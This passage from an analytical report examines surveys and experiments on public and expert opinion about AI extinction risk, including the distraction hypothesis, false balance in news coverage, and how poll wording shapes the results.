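Comparisons of expert and public views also conflict. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), voters thought large-scale harms from AI significantly more likely than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the public put the chance of a major harm event by 2050 at 35 percent, little more than half the experts' figure. The two studies covered different harms and surveyed different experts two years apart, so neither settles which group is more worried.

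The most relevant AI research on perceived agreement is about AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which people read that scientists agree about beneficial uses of AI. The messages made people think agreement was more widespread, which increased their support for AI research. A message about extinction might work differently, and writing one would first require finding a consensus among scientists.

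Climate researchers have studied the question for much longer. The *Consensus Handbook* (2018) reports that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while people on average think the figure is about 67 percent. Only 13 percent of Americans know that it is above 90 percent.

News reports can make experts seem more divided than they are. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). All participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Those who also read comments from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts largely agreed from issues on which they didn't. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that they were about one-third less likely to believe there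 was a consensus.

This casts doubt on "weight of evidence" reporting, in which journalists quote both sides but add where most experts stand. The BBC is among the organizations that adopted it, according to the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*. If Koehler's result applies to AI, ending a story about Hinton and LeCun with the survey median might not undo the impression that the two men represent equal camps. Warning readers in advance may work better. In an experiment described in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, falsely balanced articles lowered people's estimates of agreement on climate change, but explaining beforehand how such articles mislead cancelled the effect.

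Correcting readers' picture of expert opinion doesn't necessarily change what they believe about the subject. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), which involved more than 10,000 people, a message about scientific agreement substantially reduced misperceptions of what scientists think but only slightly increased belief in climate change. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* disputes an influential study of such messages and cites other studies in which the messages had no effect on people's beliefs or their support for climate policy.

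Some of this may carry over to AI. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change and GM food safety* found that perceived agreement among scientists also affects beliefs about GM food. But climate scientists agree almost unanimously about something that is already happening, while AI researchers disagree about a future event, and many give a probability instead of a yes or no. Telling readers that "the median is 5 percent" wouldn't reveal that a quarter of respondents to one survey put the risk at zero. A small chart of all the answers would show this. Researchers could test the chart by showing it to some people and a debate between two opposing experts to others, then asking both groups to guess how many experts put the risk at 10 percent or more.

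Experts can also misjudge what their colleagues think. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* surveyed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report authors. Those who expected very high or very limited warming tended to believe, wrongly, that their views were close to the average. Hinton or LeCun could make the same mistake when a reporter asks what most AI researchers think.

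Participants in the 2022 tournament gave their own answers and predicted each other's. Among the AI specialists, the fifth who predicted others' answers most accurately had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the specialists. This might mean that people with high estimates think their view is more common than it is, but the top fifth was only five people.

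## What extinction stories do to readers and to public opinion

The most common complaint about extinction stories, known as the distraction hypothesis, is that they use up concern readers would otherwise have for biased software or lost jobs. Only experiments can properly test how stories affect readers, and few exist. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. About 31 used survey experiments, eight analysed news coverage, and hardly any dealt with artificial general intelligence.

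### Three experiments on distraction

The largest direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't quietly change them to suit the results.

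The experiment had four groups of participants. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ.

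Participants then rated various risks and benefits of AI. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability, or how likely it was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up a harm's probability with its severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and the significance of the impact "if it were to occur". They used all three measures in the third experiment.

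This is how the ratings changed among people who read the extinction headlines, with adjusted p-values in brackets:

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
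| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the headlines had any effect, about three or four of the tests (69 × 0.05) would have fallen below 0.05 by chance, so the adjustment raises the p-values.

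The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In Study 1, ratings of present harms also rose, perhaps because bad news about AI makes people suspect it of other harms too. If the distraction hypothesis were right, those ratings should have fallen.

In Study 2, the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value misses the usual threshold by only about 0.001, which is too small a margin to justify dismissing the result. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt, because it was larger and its estimate was slightly positive. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16.

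Both results could still be correct, because the studies differed. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated them all. After reading about the end of humanity, people might find biased hiring software less serious without thinking it any less common. That would fit Study 2, where likelihood ratings, if anything, rose. It would also give critics reason to worry, since people may demand less action on a harm that seems minor.

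In Study 3, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if they took the words "if it were to occur" literally, because few things could have a greater impact than a catastrophe for the whole species. Some may have given existential harms a lower impact rating because they didn't believe such a catastrophe would happen.

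The paper's title states that extinction stories "do not distract", which is firmer than its conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. The introduction also uses the term p(doom) for the 5 percent median from a survey of researchers, which is a common confusion.

The experiments are good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make readers stop caring about present harms. They can't show what happens to someone who reads such stories every week for a year. ChatGPT's uniform versions of the headlines may also have been duller than those editors wrote to attract clicks. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants from Prolific, an online panel, and balanced them for gender and ideology, but the sample may not be typical in other ways.

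A more serious limit is that participants could raise one rating without lowering another. An editor with room for one AI story has to choose which risk to cover, and a committee with one afternoon for hearings faces the same choice. Critics who complain of distraction often mean this competition for space, time and money, which no survey of readers can measure.

### Space, time and money after 2023

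The months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 offer a rough check on whether such warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy during the same months.

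Funding didn't stop either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. But such grants can take many months to arrange, so this one may reflect decisions made before the warnings.

Google searches gave mixed results. Interest in algorithmic bias and AI ethics was higher after the spring than before it. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies) in interest in extinction risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, but with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most of the topics, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

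The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. The organizers answered that other international bodies and national governments were already better placed to handle present harms.

None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in AI was growing so fast that present harms could get more coverage but a smaller share of the total. If a newspaper went from 10 AI stories a month, 6 of them about present harms, to 60 stories, 24 of them about present harms, its coverage of present harms would quadruple while their share fell from 60 to 40 percent. People who believe extinction warnings distract from present harms would cite the smaller share, while people who disagree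 would cite the larger number of stories.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how people responded to about an hour of argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey before and after the event.

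The survey's respondents chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, but the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. With bands this wide, the median can shift by 20 points when a few people near the middle cross a boundary.

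People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. The fall among self-described experts comes from just two people, but the short texts that Field gave AI experts barely changed their views either.

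Soares gave the talk and wrote the study with Kestin, so he helped report how well he had persuaded the audience. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and also that people who have just heard such a talk may feel pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. They had no comparison group that heard a sceptic for an hour, and they didn't survey the audience again a month later.

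Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Their answers are therefore conditional probabilities, and someone who expected governments to step in could have put the overall risk much lower. A headline reporting that an hour's discussion convinced a Harvard audience of a 70 percent risk of extinction would leave out that condition, as well as the fact that the question covered disempowerment and that the audience was self-selected.

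### Which warnings make people act

*From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations and two other organizations, argues that extinction warnings usually lead people to believe that AI threatens humanity but not to act on that belief. It gives three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they find nothing in the story of a superintelligence to connect with their own lives.

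The paper reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for regulation. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction would need to say so, though, or people might feel tricked when they found out.

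Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue.

About 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two priorities, which is roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5 percent ranked AI that high. Voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were therefore almost no more likely to make it a priority. But saying they "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who can't pay the rent may put prices and wages first and still care about human extinction.

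Job losses are easier to picture than extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and described a line of self-driving trucks running day and night along the motorway near his home. People who object to a data centre also have a specific building to oppose and a local official to blame. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which quotes Theusch, reports that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections.

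The events of September 2026 are harder to reconcile with the paper. Jacob Coxon's post didn't mention jobs or children, yet politicians in two countries responded within days. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wanted to "pump the brakes" and introduce mandatory safeguards and testing.

A message test may have missed this because it compares messages without the people and events that make them news. An unattributed paragraph about extinction could easily score badly in a survey, while the same claim from a departing employee, backed by his colleagues, reached the Senate. But the paper argued about sustained mobilization, which a few weeks of attention can't refute. Better evidence would be whether voters who worry about extinction still call their representatives in a year, and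 whether they do so as often as people who live near a planned data centre.

Campaigners may also do better to warn about people misusing AI than about either extinction or everyday harms. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. Campaigners who warn about misuse can describe deaths on a very large scale without asking anyone to believe in a machine with its own goals.

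### One public, many percentages

Depending on the question, the share of people who seem to worry about extinction from AI can be anywhere from 6 to 73 percent:

| What people had to do | When and where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name their two most important political issues | US voters, May–June 2026 | 6% named AI |
| List three likely causes of human extinction, with no suggestions | Britain, 2024 | 9% listed AI |
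| Choose likely causes of extinction from a list | 2023 | About 17% chose AI |
| Say how likely extinction from AI is | US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% said likely |
| Say how concerned they are that a technology will end the human race | US, March 2026 | 41% concerned |
| Agree or disagree with the 22-word statement of 2023 | US voters, July 2023 | 70% agreed |
| Say how concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | US, September 2026 | 73% concerned |

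Wording explains a good deal of the difference between these polls' results, though the polls also took place at different times and not all in the same country. The British figure comes from the research group Rethink Priorities, which asked 1,452 adults to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. Climate change came first with 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42 percent. Even asteroids and other cosmic events, at 25 percent, were far ahead of AI.

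When the polling company YouGov included AI in a list of possible causes of extinction and let people choose up to three, almost twice as many picked it as had named it in the British survey's open question. YouGov's respondents chose only about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the British survey wrote down three. Rethink Priorities suggests that extinction from AI may not occur to people until they see it in print, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly. The format also changed the ranking. Climate change led the open question, but nuclear war leads YouGov's lists. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55 percent chose nuclear war and 34 percent chose climate change.

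It is easy to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority," because agreeing doesn't require giving up another priority. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with that statement. So did about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates the following year, and 93 percent of the audience at a talk by Soares before he spoke.

Small words such as "will" and "could" also matter in poll questions. In March 2026 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-one percent were very or somewhat concerned, and 45 percent were not. Six months later Quinnipiac found 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", as its press release put it. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 100 can reasonably worry about what could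 potentially happen but has little reason to fear that it will. Quinnipiac also asked specifically about AI, and it published its poll after warnings about rogue agents and about three weeks after Coxon's post. The two results don't show how much of the 32-point difference comes from the wording and how much from the news.

In the same YouGov survey, 84 percent of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy. People worried much more about present harms than about the end of humanity, as they did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

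Headlines about polls often convey more emotion than the answers do. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. People can believe that without being terrified.

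Even when pollsters ask a general question about AI, the results depend on the answer choices. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people take it. In one of the surveys, 52 percent were "more concerned than excited", 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Without that option, both of the other figures might have been higher. But Roser found more negative than positive views in all five surveys, so this conclusion doesn't depend on one pollster's wording.

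The conclusion holds only for Americans. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

Wording also affects what people seem to want done. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 47 percent chose slowing down from four options, and another 30 percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". People more readily support a stop when it sounds temporary and comes with a reason.

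### Did the news change people's minds?

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. Sixty-four percent thought it was too fast and 8 percent too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll came less than three weeks after Coxon's post, so it would be natural to attribute the result to the post or its coverage.

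But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same thing in February, when 63 percent said too quickly. The comparison isn't exact, because Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did. Among those with an opinion, 75 percent (63 ÷ 84) said too quickly. The two polls could therefore support the claim that worry was stable, or even that it fell over the summer, but they don't show that it rose.

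Quinnipiac's polls allow a fairer comparison because they asked the same question twice. In March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53 percent did. Coxon's warning and everything that followed hadn't made people gloomier about their own lives, though people could still have become more worried about humanity's future.

Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described the March result as "an 11% increase" since the previous April, which is ambiguous. If that means 11 percentage points, the earlier figure was 44 percent; if it means 11 percent, the earlier figure was about 50 percent, and opinion had changed half as much.

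Long series of identical questions are rare, as Our World in Data points out. One of the best comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned than excited about AI:

| When Pew asked | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
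| June 2026 | 52% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the period of the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction. In the same months, millions of people first used ChatGPT, teachers found pupils using it for homework and employers began to talk about replacing staff. Any of these last three developments could have raised concern even without stories about extinction. Coverage can also follow opinion, because editors who notice that readers are anxious about AI will commission more articles about it.

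After that, Pew's line is flat for three years, although AI 2027 and much else appeared in the meantime. Gallup (2026), by contrast, found that American attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Pew's question may miss such changes, since a person who goes from slightly worried to very worried gives the same answer both times.

Overall averages can also hide differences between political groups. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. If coverage of extinction had simply frightened everyone who saw it, conservatives should have become more worried too. In the one large count that compared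 them, right-leaning outlets even mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones.

Party loyalty is a more likely explanation. President Trump opposed slowing AI and called fears of human extinction a hoax, so worrying about AI had become a way to disagree with him. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. But people choose their news partly by party, so liberals and conservatives may have read different stories about the same warnings.

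A pollster who happened to be interviewing people on 8 September could separate some of these causes. People who answered on the morning before Coxon posted would have lived through the same three years of AI news as those who answered two days later, with the same products and the same president. If the pollster had reached similar people on both days, a sudden difference in their answers would be much better evidence of an effect than a trend in yearly polls.
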